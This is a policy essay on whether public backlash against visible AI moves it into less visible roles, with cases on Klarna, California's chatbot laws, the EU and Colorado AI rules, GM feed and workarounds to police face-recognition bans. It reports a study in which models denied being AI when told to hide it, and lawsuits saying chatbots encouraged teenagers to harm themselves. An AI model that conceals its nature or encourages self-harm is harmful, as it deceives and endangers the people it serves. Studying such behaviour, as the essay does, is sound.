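In February 2024 Klarna, a buy-now-pay-later company, announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and that it did the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

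The change was much smaller than the headlines suggested. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the new scheme had two freelance agents at the time, and that a spokesperson described Klarna as "very much still AI-first". Klarna told CX Dive that the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, the same share as at its launch. Siemiatkowski hoped the new recruits would replace Klarna's thousands of outsourced workers, so they would mostly take work from other people rather than from the AI.

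Siemiatkowski said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, pointed to customers' growing frustration with impersonal service. Both explanations could be right, since managers learn about poor service largely from customers. But Geller was commenting from outside the company, and Siemiatkowski did not mention a boycott or a loss of customers.

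Klarna said that response times had improved by 82% since the launch and that repeat issues had fallen by 25%, which is hard to reconcile with lower quality. A test by the technology writer Gergely Orosz suggests an explanation. He found that the bot recited the company's documents accurately and quickly passed him on to a person, acting "basically as a filter". Such a bot would answer easy questions quickly but do little for anyone with a hard one.

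Klarna kept the assistant in public view and promised an easier way to bypass it, which is a form of improvement. Its internal use of AI was also growing before the change of tone. In December 2024 Siemiatkowski boasted that staff were "rallying to deploy as much efficiency AI as they can", and he gave efficiency as the motive.

Neither company's case supports the idea that backlash moves AI into the background, but both announced their retreats, and a more secretive company might have acted differently. Klarna's promise of more human contact also leaves open how much of its agents' writing comes from AI.

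### A right to reach a person

California lawmakers responded to frustration with chatbots by proposing a bill, AB 1609, to give customers a way around them. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced it in January 2026, and a district of the Communications Workers of America, a union, sponsored it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) begins by observing that AI chatbots are increasingly common "and everybody hates them". It cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately, though most of that group would not wait longer than five minutes.

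Business groups fought the bill. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that it would impose significant costs on companies and raise prices for consumers, and could make service worse. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Lawmaker Proposes Guaranteed Access to Human Customer Service* reported that the original version gave companies five minutes to connect a customer to a person. The final version gives them 15 minutes, which is longer than most people in the survey said they would wait.

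Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on September 28, 2026. According to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026), he promised "less time running in circles with customer service chatbots". The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may not present a chatbot as human and must disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person would probably be misled. When a customer asks for a person, they must make a good faith effort to provide one within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day.

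Enforcement is weak. Only public prosecutors can sue, so a customer who never reaches a person can complain but depends on a prosecutor to take the case. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A company meets the "good faith" standard if it uses commercially reasonable practices designed to comply.

The law also does not regulate most of the AI behind the conversation. Suppose an airline's chatbot refuses a customer a $300 refund, and she asks for a person. AI may draft everything the human agent writes to her, and a separate program may already have rejected the refund. AB 1609 requires the agent to be a natural person who provides direct service, but it does not require him to write his own replies or have the power to overturn the decision. The refund program falls outside the law's definition of a chatbot if it has no natural language interface.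 It is less clear whether the disclosure rule covers the drafting tool, but it probably doesn't, because the customer is interacting with a human being.

The law could encourage this arrangement. If 600 customers an hour ask a hypothetical company for a person and each conversation takes ten minutes, the company needs at least 100 agents. If AI drafting cuts the time to six minutes, it needs at least 60. A company that has to offer more human contact therefore has more reason to give its agents AI. If that happened, backlash would have moved AI out of customers' sight through a law. This is only a prediction so far, and it would be hard to confirm because faster agents save money with or without AB 1609.

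A federal bill would go a little further. *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section*, from Senator Gallego's office, describes rules that would require companies to disclose at the start of a conversation that they are using AI for customer service. Customers could then ask for an immediate transfer to a human operator in the United States. Much of the rest of the bill concerns jobs, including a five-year bar on new federal grants for companies that move call centres abroad. The California committee described federal efforts on customer service as unsuccessful as of June 2026.

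The federal disclosure rule might cover an AI tool that drafts an agent's replies, since the summary refers broadly to AI used for customer service. But the remedy is a transfer to a person, which doesn't help a customer who is already talking to one. The summary also doesn't mention any right to have a person reconsider a refund decision. The bill would also require companies to certify every year to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that they comply. Officials could check these certifications without waiting for a complaint, although each company would be vouching for itself.

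Politicians have also regulated some back-end AI. Two days after signing AB 1609, Newsom approved laws that stop employers from relying solely on AI when they discipline or fire someone. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that employers must also disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff. The state's labour federation welcomed the package as a response to workers' demands. Unions can evidently direct political anger at systems the public never sees, which is evidence against the idea that only visible AI provokes a backlash. But a rule against relying *solely* on AI may have the same gap as AB 1609, because a manager might satisfy it by approving the program's recommendation after a brief look.

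### AI inside the phone line

AI that does talk to customers is also becoming harder to recognise. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge et al., 2026) describes a shift from stand-alone AI services to AI embedded in other channels. Until recently, people mostly used AI by visiting a chatbot's website or talking to a device such as Amazon's Alexa, so they knew they were using AI. Developers now sell voice models that businesses can connect to their phone systems, websites and apps. Someone who calls a support line can't see an on-screen label, and the voice may sound human.

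This makes AI less visible without moving it into the background, because it still talks to the customer. Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, attribute the shift to better technology and easy integration rather than public hostility, so their account fits the rival explanation better than the claim.

Some researchers want AI models to identify themselves whenever a user asks directly, because a business can leave a label off its website. They ran 7,000 text tests and 42,000 voice tests to see whether current models do this. The models often said they were AI when instructed only to be helpful. They did so much less often when told to play a character, such as a woman called Jane, and almost never when told to hide that they were AI, so a business can conceal its AI with a single sentence of instructions.

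AB 1609 should take effect on January 1, 2027. From then on, a large company that does this to its customer service bot in California will be breaking the law as soon as the bot claims to be human. A prosecutor could easily check by calling the support line and asking. The same call would not uncover AI that works behind a human agent. The airline's agent could truthfully say he was human while reading out an AI-written reply about a refund that another program had refused.

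## Companion chatbots and the laws that followed

Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a character on Character.AI, an app that lets users chat with invented personalities. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, says that chatbots encouraged both boys to harm themselves. Setzer's mother sued Character.AI in October 2024, and Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025.

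Both lawsuits quote the boys' conversations at length. Chatbots suit complaint-driven oversight in one respect, because they leave a transcript that a parent can read and a court can use as evidence. But neither boy had complained, and their parents learned what the chatbots had written only after the boys had died. The parents' complaints then helped bring about a federal inquiry and several laws.

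### What the new rules require

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and how they make money from keeping users engaged. The orders, prompted by complaints, were close to an inspection, because the FTC can demand such information without accusing a company of breaking the law.

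California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the operator of a companion chatbot to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The operator must also publish and follow a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images.

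SB 243 is easier to enforce than AB 1609, California's later law on customer service chatbots, because people injured by a violation can sue, not just prosecutors. Injured people can claim at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, so the state will receive some information even if nobody complains.

The GUARD Act, a federal bill, would ban AI companions for minors. According to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026), it would also require chatbots to tell all users that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously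 on April 30, 2026, after more than 400 parents had written in support. Raine's and Setzer's mothers attended the vote.

Critics think the bill covers too much. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, argues that it restricts free speech, depends on flawed age checks and takes the decision away from parents. The bill defines companions to include chatbots designed to show empathy and ask personal questions, and ITIF says this could deprive teenagers of useful tutors and coaches. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups also object to the bill's broad language.

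The bill was still waiting for a Senate vote in late June. That month the House passed its own child safety package by a large majority, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes disagreements with the Senate that could keep it from becoming law. In August another Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". States have moved faster, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026).

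### What Character.AI offered instead

On October 29, 2025, the day after Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit, as Fortune (2025) reported. The company also introduced a system to estimate users' ages. It said news reports and questions from regulators had influenced the decision. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) notes that a growing number of families had sued. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle with Setzer's mother and several other families.

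This is backlash in the strict sense, since it cost the company money and the company lost part of its audience. It is also better evidence of motive than anything from McDonald's or Klarna, because Character.AI cited outside pressure.

However, the company kept its AI visible to teenagers. It offered them Stories, a feature that lets them choose how characters and a plot develop. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes the feature as an effort to keep them on the app. They can also make videos and streams with the characters, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, and parents can see reports on their child's activity. Teenagers using Stories still know that they are using AI. Character.AI combined withdrawal with improvement by replacing one product for minors with a more limited one in public view.

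The AI may nevertheless have become harder to oversee, because teenagers who lose a favourite character can lie about their age or switch to a smaller app that doesn't check it. Such an app might have no parental reports and be too obscure for the FTC to notice. In this case a rule could cause users to move, whereas the original claim is about companies moving their AI. It is unclear how often this happens. It depends largely on how well the age checks work, and Bloomberg Government reports that some people doubted from the start that they would.

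### Personified AI keeps growing

If the public penalised AI for having a name and a personality, companies should be offering less of it. Instead, they are building more. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together had billions of monthly users by late 2025, according to Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*

Agents that act for their users are spreading quickly too. In October 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's Muse agent in a month and a half, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September for subscribers on its more expensive plans. On December 2 it opened them to people paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. A Dot can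 browse the web, send email and buy things without waiting for an instruction each time.

Some of those 10 million people may have set up a Muse account and tried it only once, but the numbers are still strong evidence against a general penalty for personified AI. They fit the ABC News poll, in which most Americans said AI was bad for society but half said it was good for them personally. The penalty is much narrower than the first link suggests. It falls on particular uses, such as emotional companionship for children, while companies keep adding named assistants for adults.

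These agents can also be visible to one person and hidden from another. If a Dot emails a plumber to dispute a bill, its owner knows that a personified AI wrote the message, but the plumber may not. More agents could therefore mean more undisclosed AI, even though their owners chose them enthusiastically.

### Have chatbots distracted lawmakers?

Public anger could also affect oversight without changing where companies use AI. Legislatures have limited time, so lawmakers busy regulating chatbots might neglect programs that decide who gets a job or a loan. At first sight, the dates support this.

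| Place | Rules on AI that people see | Rules on AI that helps decide about them |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Chatbots have had to disclose that they are AI since August 2, 2026, and a ban on "nudification" has applied since December 2, 2026 | Duties for high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
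| Colorado | Governor signed a chatbot law on May 29, 2026 | 2024 law moved from February to June 2026, then gave way to a narrower law due to start on January 1, 2027 |
| California | SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026 | Privacy rules approved in September 2025, with compliance due by January 1, 2027 |

But the same pattern could be a coincidence. If chatbots did distract lawmakers, anger about chatbots should have come before the delays, and the people responsible for the delays should have had some reason to put decision systems aside.

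#### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Its strictest rules short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems, which include programs used in recruitment, education, policing and credit scoring, but not those that detect financial fraud. Chatbots and deepfakes mostly face transparency rules, and most other AI faces few rules or none. The general-purpose models behind many of these products have separate rules.

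A company that sells a high-risk program for ranking job applicants will have to manage its risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works and design it so that a person can oversee it. Authorities will be able to ask for the documents whether or not an applicant complains, so these duties will be enforced mostly through inspection.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed both dates. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI used as a safety component in regulated products. Data protection and discrimination law still apply in the meantime, but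 authorities will wait another 16 months for the paperwork that would make many of these systems easier to check.

The same amendment banned AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The EU left the disclosure rule for chatbots on schedule. Since August 2, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

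EU institutions gave several reasons for the delay, including that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the amendment through Parliament, spoke of "establishing legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the amendment as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive. *AI Act changes*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, also reports "intense lobbying" to postpone the high-risk duties.

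None of these reasons involves time spent on chatbots. The distraction theory also doesn't fit the order of events. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, whereas the ban followed worldwide outrage in 2026 over nude images made by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok.

The outrage might still have made the delay easier to justify to the public. Politicians could announce a popular ban together with a technical-sounding delay, and the official announcements did mention both. But there is no sign that the delay would have failed without the ban. Industry pressure and the lack of standards are enough to explain it.

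#### Colorado

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI decision systems. It would have required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, or unlawful differences in how a program treats groups such as women or older people. Companies using high-risk systems would also have had to assess the systems' impact every year and report any discrimination they found to the state's attorney general.

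These duties never took effect. Colorado moved the starting date from February to June 2026 amid criticism from industry, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, and on April 27, 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14. It is due to apply from January 1, 2027, though xAI's lawsuit could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

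Colorado's replacement AI law relies much more on complaints. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), companies must tell people when they use a covered program. If a decision goes against someone, the company must describe the program's role within 30 days, and the person can then correct wrong data and ask a human to reconsider. Developers must give their customers technical documentation, and both must keep records for at least three years.

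Suppose a program rejects 900 applicants for jobs at a Denver company, and it rejects people over 50 twice as often as equally qualified younger ones. If 2% of those rejected ask for a review, the company looks again at 18 cases. A manager might overturn a few of these decisions without noticing that age was the problem, because the pattern appears only when someone compares the groups. A proper impact assessment under the old law would have included that comparison. The attorney general could still find the bias by asking for the records, but would need some reason to look. Until 2030, if the attorney general thought a violation could be fixed, the company would also get 60 days to fix it before facing a lawsuit.

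An individual applicant is still better off with the new law's notice than with none, because she learns that a program was involved. The law makes hidden AI more visible but requires fewer routine checks of it.

Colorado changed the law mostly because of concerns about burdens on business. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) cites fears of overregulation, the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's delay. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both versions, called the first "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts that Polis had reservations even when he signed the original. He signed it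 in May 2024, five months before Setzer's mother filed her lawsuit.

Colorado's legislature also addressed both chatbots and back-end AI in its 2026 session. Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that it replaced the decision law and passed a chatbot law that covers suicide prevention, sexual content and parental controls for minors. It also set rules for health insurers that use AI to review treatment, and passed a bill against using surveillance data to set individual prices and wages. Polis vetoed the surveillance bill, but its passage suggests that chatbots had not distracted the legislature from back-end AI.

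#### California

California approved new privacy rules on automated decisions three weeks before Newsom signed SB 243. A business that uses a program to make significant decisions about people, such as those about jobs or loans, must notify them beforehand and explain on request how the program reached its result. People can often opt out. The rules also require some businesses to assess the risks of their data processing and send information about the assessments to the state's privacy agency, which adds a form of inspection.

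The agency had narrowed the rules in May 2025, after businesses and Newsom objected to their scope and cost. As in Colorado, the objections were about burdens on business. Earlier drafts covered programs that helped a person decide, but the final version covers only those that fully or largely replace human judgement. A company could avoid the rules by having an employee properly review the program's output.

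On the day in October 2025 that Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have limited employers' use of AI to discipline and fire workers. This looks like better evidence of distraction, but he also vetoed a stricter bill on companion chatbots for children that day, so he wasn't simply favouring chatbot rules over workplace rules. Less than a year later, he signed limits on the use of AI in discipline and firing.

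#### A simpler explanation

There is therefore little evidence that chatbots took lawmakers' attention away from decision systems. The dates do show that lawmakers act faster and face less resistance when the public is angry about something it can see. The EU's nudification ban took effect within a year of the Grok scandal, while its duties for hiring software will start more than three years after the AI Act became law.

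An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 made the same distinction. It criticised Colorado's law by name and told officials to propose a federal law that would override state AI rules but not child safety laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September 2026 would also override state AI laws, while letting the federal government block unsafe models.

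Culpepper's work on quiet politics would predict this. Business groups had more influence over the rules on scoring and hiring because few voters were following the issue, and they would probably have had that influence even if chatbots had never upset anyone. Calming the public about chatbots would therefore not improve oversight of decision systems, and could weaken the rules on chatbots as well.

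### The case that backlash widens regulation

Some writers, such as Darrell West in Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), expect backlash to increase oversight of AI in general. He says advocates promise wide benefits from a new technology, then problems accumulate and the public calls for intervention, as happened with cars, television and the internet. Policymakers usually respond with new rules, and politicians who dismiss people's worries lose credibility. West thinks the same will happen with AI because distrust of it crosses party lines.

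West doesn't expect anger to stop at chatbots, because the worries he lists include privacy, security breaches and racial bias in facial recognition. When he wrote in May 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 that July, which supports his view. The retreats in Colorado and the EU count against it so far. West could reply that such cycles take decades, which may be true but makes his prediction hard to test.

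People who want to slow unsafe AI development argue that public hostility could help even if it produces no major law. It encourages journalists to investigate and employees to speak out, since both expect a receptive audience. Companies also make safety promises to appease the public, and even an insincere promise gives activists and investors something to hold them to. Hostility also makes every new project riskier, because a state prosecutor or city council might oppose it. Supporters of this view say public opinion is better at stopping things than at starting them, and some concede that it might drive companies to work in secret.

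That asymmetry is a problem for back-end AI in particular. Public anger can stop a data centre because the developer needs permission to build it. A company usually needs no permission to start scoring job applicants with AI, so the program keeps running unless somebody passes a new rule and defends it for years against people who find it expensive. Colorado passed such a rule but failed to defend it.

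Employees and journalists might help more, because they can expose a system that the people it affects never see. A clerk who notices that a program rejects most older applicants is more likely to tell a reporter if she thinks readers will care. Backlash against chatbots could then improve oversight of hidden AI without any new law, though the companion chatbot cases include no example of this.

### Are specialised tools easier to inspect?

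Even if backlash moves AI away from conversation, that may not make it harder to oversee. Ghosh and colleagues argue that chatbots are themselves hard to scrutinise. A chatbot usually gives one fluent answer without showing the choices behind it, and users who doubt the answer have to work out how to challenge it. They would prefer more AI that "sits quietly inside existing tools and workflows", taking defined inputs and producing outputs that people can check.

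A tool with one job is easier to test than a companion chatbot because it has a clear standard for success. An auditor can feed the same 10,000 loan applications into two versions of a program and compare the errors. If developers build the program from separate parts, she can find the part that fails and ask them to replace it. A companion chatbot may respond differently to each user over months of conversation, so even a large sample may miss the exchange that harms someone.

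This is a good argument against assuming that less visible AI must be less overseeable. But the paper is mostly about people who choose to use a tool. A scientist who runs AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, can inspect its output and compare it with an experiment. A job applicant doesn't operate the program that ranks her and may never see the ranking. The employer can check the ranking but may have little reason to, particularly if the program saves money and its mistakes harm people the employer never hires.

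The paper's comparison of harms reflects this. It rates "General AI", which includes automated decision systems, as strongly associated with problems of transparency and contestability, the same rating it gives chatbots built on large language models. Task-specific AI gets a better rating, but the paper's examples are scientific programs such as AlphaFold and a weather model. The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement and did not measure how often auditors find faults in each kind of system.

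Ghosh and colleagues recommend that governments require transparency when they buy AI for public services, education and health care. Such a requirement would matter more than whether the program is a chatbot. A hiring tool with clear inputs and outputs is easy to inspect only if an inspector has access to it. Under Colorado's new law, the technical documentation goes mainly to the employer, and the rejected applicant gets a plain-language description of the program's role.

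## After a rejection: genetically modified food and police face recognition

The chatbot laws are too recent to show where companies will use AI in ten years, but two other technologies have a longer record. European shoppers rejected genetically modified (GM) food in the late 1990s, and American cities started banning police face recognition in 2019. Both technologies stayed in use where most people don't notice them, but European regulators kept far more control over GM food than city councils did over face recognition.

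### GM food in Europe

In February 1996 the British supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling purée made from GM tomatoes, in clearly labelled cans that cost less than ordinary purée. Shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans in three years. Public opinion then turned against GM food. American exporters had started shipping GM soya mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which processed foods contained it, and the "mad cow" crisis had made them distrust official assurances about food. In August 1998 the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his experiments. Other scientists disputed his results, but by early 1999 several newspapers were campaigning against GM food. That year the large British chains took GM ingredients out of their own-brand products, and many shops and manufacturers elsewhere in western Europe did the same.

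EU law had required labels on most foods containing GM soya or maize since 1998. Unlike an advertiser using an AI-generated picture, a manufacturer therefore couldn't keep the ingredient without disclosing it, and most manufacturers replaced it.

European farmers kept feeding GM soya to their animals. According to the European Commission, the EU imported 18.5 million tonnes of soybean meal and 13.5 million tonnes of soybeans in 2013, mostly for livestock. Almost 90% came from Brazil, Argentina, the United States and Paraguay, where GM varieties made up between 89% and 100% of the soya crop. If exports had the same GM share as the crops, those four countries sent about 27 million tonnes of GM soya, or more than four-fifths of the EU's total imports. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because some Brazilian growers keep conventional soya separate for buyers who pay extra.

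Because of how the EU wrote its rules, shoppers seldom learn about this. Regulation 1829/2003 requires authorisation and labels for food and feed that contain or are made from GM organisms, with an exception for accidental traces of up to 0.9% of an ingredient. Under Regulation 1830/2003, each business in the supply chain must tell the next one in writing that a product is GM, and keep the record for five years.

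| Product | GM label required? | Who sees the label |
|---|---|---|
| Tofu made from GM soya | Yes | Shopper |
| Cooking oil made from GM soya | Yes | Shopper |
| Animal feed made from GM soya | Yes | Farmer |
| Meat, milk and eggs from animals given that feed | No | Nobody |
| Cheese made with an enzyme from a GM microbe | No | Nobody |

The first regulation covers food produced "from" a GM organism but not food produced "with" one, and the test is whether the food contains material from the GM source. A cow digests the soya, so lawmakers treated her milk as produced "with" it. They treated enzymes that only assist in processing, such as those that curdle milk for cheese, the same way.

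A label on milk would also be hard to enforce, because a laboratory can't normally tell from the milk what the cow ate. But this can't fully explain why there isn't one, since refined soya oil often contains no detectable GM material either, and the EU enforces the label on the oil through paper records. A label on animal products would have appeared on much of Europe's meat, milk and eggs, so farmers and feed companies had a strong reason to oppose it. Some shoppers wanted these labels, and in 2007 Greenpeace delivered a petition for them with a million signatures. In 2008 Germany created a voluntary "without genetic engineering" label that also covers what the animals ate.

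GM feed still needs the same approval as GM food. A company must submit safety data and a method for detecting its crop, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the application, and the Commission and member states decide. Authorisations last ten years. Public rejection made approval stricter for a while, and the EU approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004.

Inspectors also used these powers on products that shoppers never see. In 2009 European ports turned away about 200,000 tonnes of American soya because it contained traces of GM maize that the EU had not authorised. The feed industry complained about the cost, and in 2011 the EU began to allow traces of up to 0.1% in feed if the crop was already under review for approval. The visibility of GM products therefore fell much more than oversight of them did.

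Oversight of enzymes was weaker. Only a few countries, including France and Denmark, required approval for them before a 2008 law introduced safety reviews across the EU. More than ten years later, the EU still had not finished its list of approved enzymes.

It isn't clear that the backlash moved GM soya from food into animal feed. GM soya reached European farms at about the same time as it reached the shops, and feed companies would have bought it whatever shoppers thought, because it was cheap and plentiful. British supermarkets at first promised that their chickens ate no GM feed, but Tesco, Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op dropped that promise in 2013, saying that non-GM soya had become scarce. The hidden use in feed grew because of supply, while GM food, which still needed a label, stayed off the shelves.

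### Nanotechnology and the fear of another GM

Food companies learned from the reaction to GM food to say little about their work on nanotechnology, which Lord Krebs described in a House of Lords debate as "manipulating matter on the scale of atoms or molecules" (Hansard, *Nanotechnologies and Food*, 2010). They hoped to use it for products such as lower-fat mayonnaise and packaging that keeps food fresh for longer.

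In January 2010 the Lords Science and Technology Committee published a report, also called *Nanotechnologies and Food*, that criticised food companies for refusing to publish or discuss their nanotechnology research. The committee accepted that companies were right to worry about how the public would react but called their refusal unhelpful, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Committee criticises food industry over nanotechnologies* (2010). It warned that this reluctance could itself provoke a backlash like the one against GM foods, as Food Manufacture's *Food industry ‘too secretive’ about research into nanotechnology* (2010) reported. Krebs, who led the inquiry and had once chaired the Food Standards Agency, told Just Food that the lesson of GM was that "secrecy breeds mistrust".

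The companies seem to have gone quiet about nanotechnology because the public had rejected a different product, though it had not rejected nanotechnology itself. But companies also keep research secret from competitors, and the committee could not measure how much of the silence came from fear of the public.

The committee asked the Food Standards Agency to keep a public register of foods and packaging that contain nanomaterials, rather than require a label on every packet. It also asked for a confidential database of research that companies would have to contribute to, which would have let the regulator oversee work that shoppers could not see. The EU, by contrast, has required manufacturers since December 2014 to put the word "nano" after any engineered nanomaterial in a list of ingredients. French inspectors still found undeclared nanoparticles in foods they tested a few years later.

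### Face searches in the next town

Face recognition software compares a photo of an unknown person, often from a security camera, with a database of faces and returns the closest matches. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its government from using it, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*. Many more bans followed the protests over George Floyd's murder in 2020. Supporters cited the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit and a federal study that found more errors for people of colour. By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted for a ban.

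Some officials expected the bans to fail. A Pittsburgh councillor warned colleagues in 2020 that the city's police could still get face recognition results through the state of Pennsylvania, and called the ban "window dressing". The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and raised the same problem. MacMillan (2024), reporting for The Washington Post, documented how officers in two cities had got around the bans there.

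Austin's ban covers information from face recognition as well as the software, so officers could not lawfully ask someone else to run a search for them, but some did. Police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, had access to Clearview AI, a program that searches billions of images from social media and other websites. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed Leander police at least six times to ask for a search. In at least seven other cases, Leander police sent results without a clear request. One Austin detective wrote that the robbery unit had recommended a Leander officer. San Francisco police asked other agencies for at least five searches, none of which found a match. The Austin and San Francisco departments both said they had not authorised the requests.

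These emails are better evidence that a rejection pushes AI out of sight than anything from McDonald's or Klarna. The officers lost a tool because of a public backlash, then went to a neighbouring department to use the same kind of tool for the same purpose.

The suspects noticed little difference, however, because police face recognition was already nearly invisible to them. MacMillan found that investigators rarely mention it in their reports even where it is legal, and that prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about it. The Austin officers mainly avoided scrutiny by their own city. The city's ban allows exceptions for imminent danger, but only with the city manager's approval. The detectives emailed Leander instead.

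San Francisco's rules have an exception that could encourage a more careful workaround. Under the city code, as published by American Legal Publishing, a department may use face recognition results it didn't ask for, as long as it logs them in an annual report. Chesa Boudin, the former district attorney, says police sent neighbouring agencies "be on the lookout" fliers with photos of suspects, knowing that someone might run a face recognition search and send back a name. A police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

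That annual report revealed the five San Francisco searches, so the inspection part of the law worked. Enforcement failed, though, because the police department admitted that the searches broke the law but faced no consequences from the city. Secure Justice, a group that monitors police surveillance, later sued, and its director said the city had broken its surveillance law at least 60 times, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. In Austin, the searches came to light only through public records requests and anonymous sources.

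### The private cameras of New Orleans

New Orleans had a much larger workaround. Its council banned face recognition in December 2020, a month after The Lens revealed that police were using it despite years of denials (*New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, 2020). In 2022 the council let police use it again, with restrictions. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reported that an early draft also required a judge's approval for each search, but judges objected that they didn't understand the technology well enough.

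Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, has access to about 5,000 cameras on private buildings in the city. From early 2023, more than 200 of them scanned passers-by for people on a watch list and sent alerts to police officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) describes how far this departed from the procedure the council had approved.

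| What the 2022 rules required | What happened with the alerts |
|---|---|
| Police search for a specific suspect in a violent crime | Cameras scanned everyone, and at least four people arrested faced only nonviolent charges |
| An officer sends a still image to a state centre | Software sent matches straight to officers' phones |
| At least two trained examiners agree on a match | Officers quickly researched the match themselves |
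| Police give the council details of their searches | The council's reports included none of the arrests |

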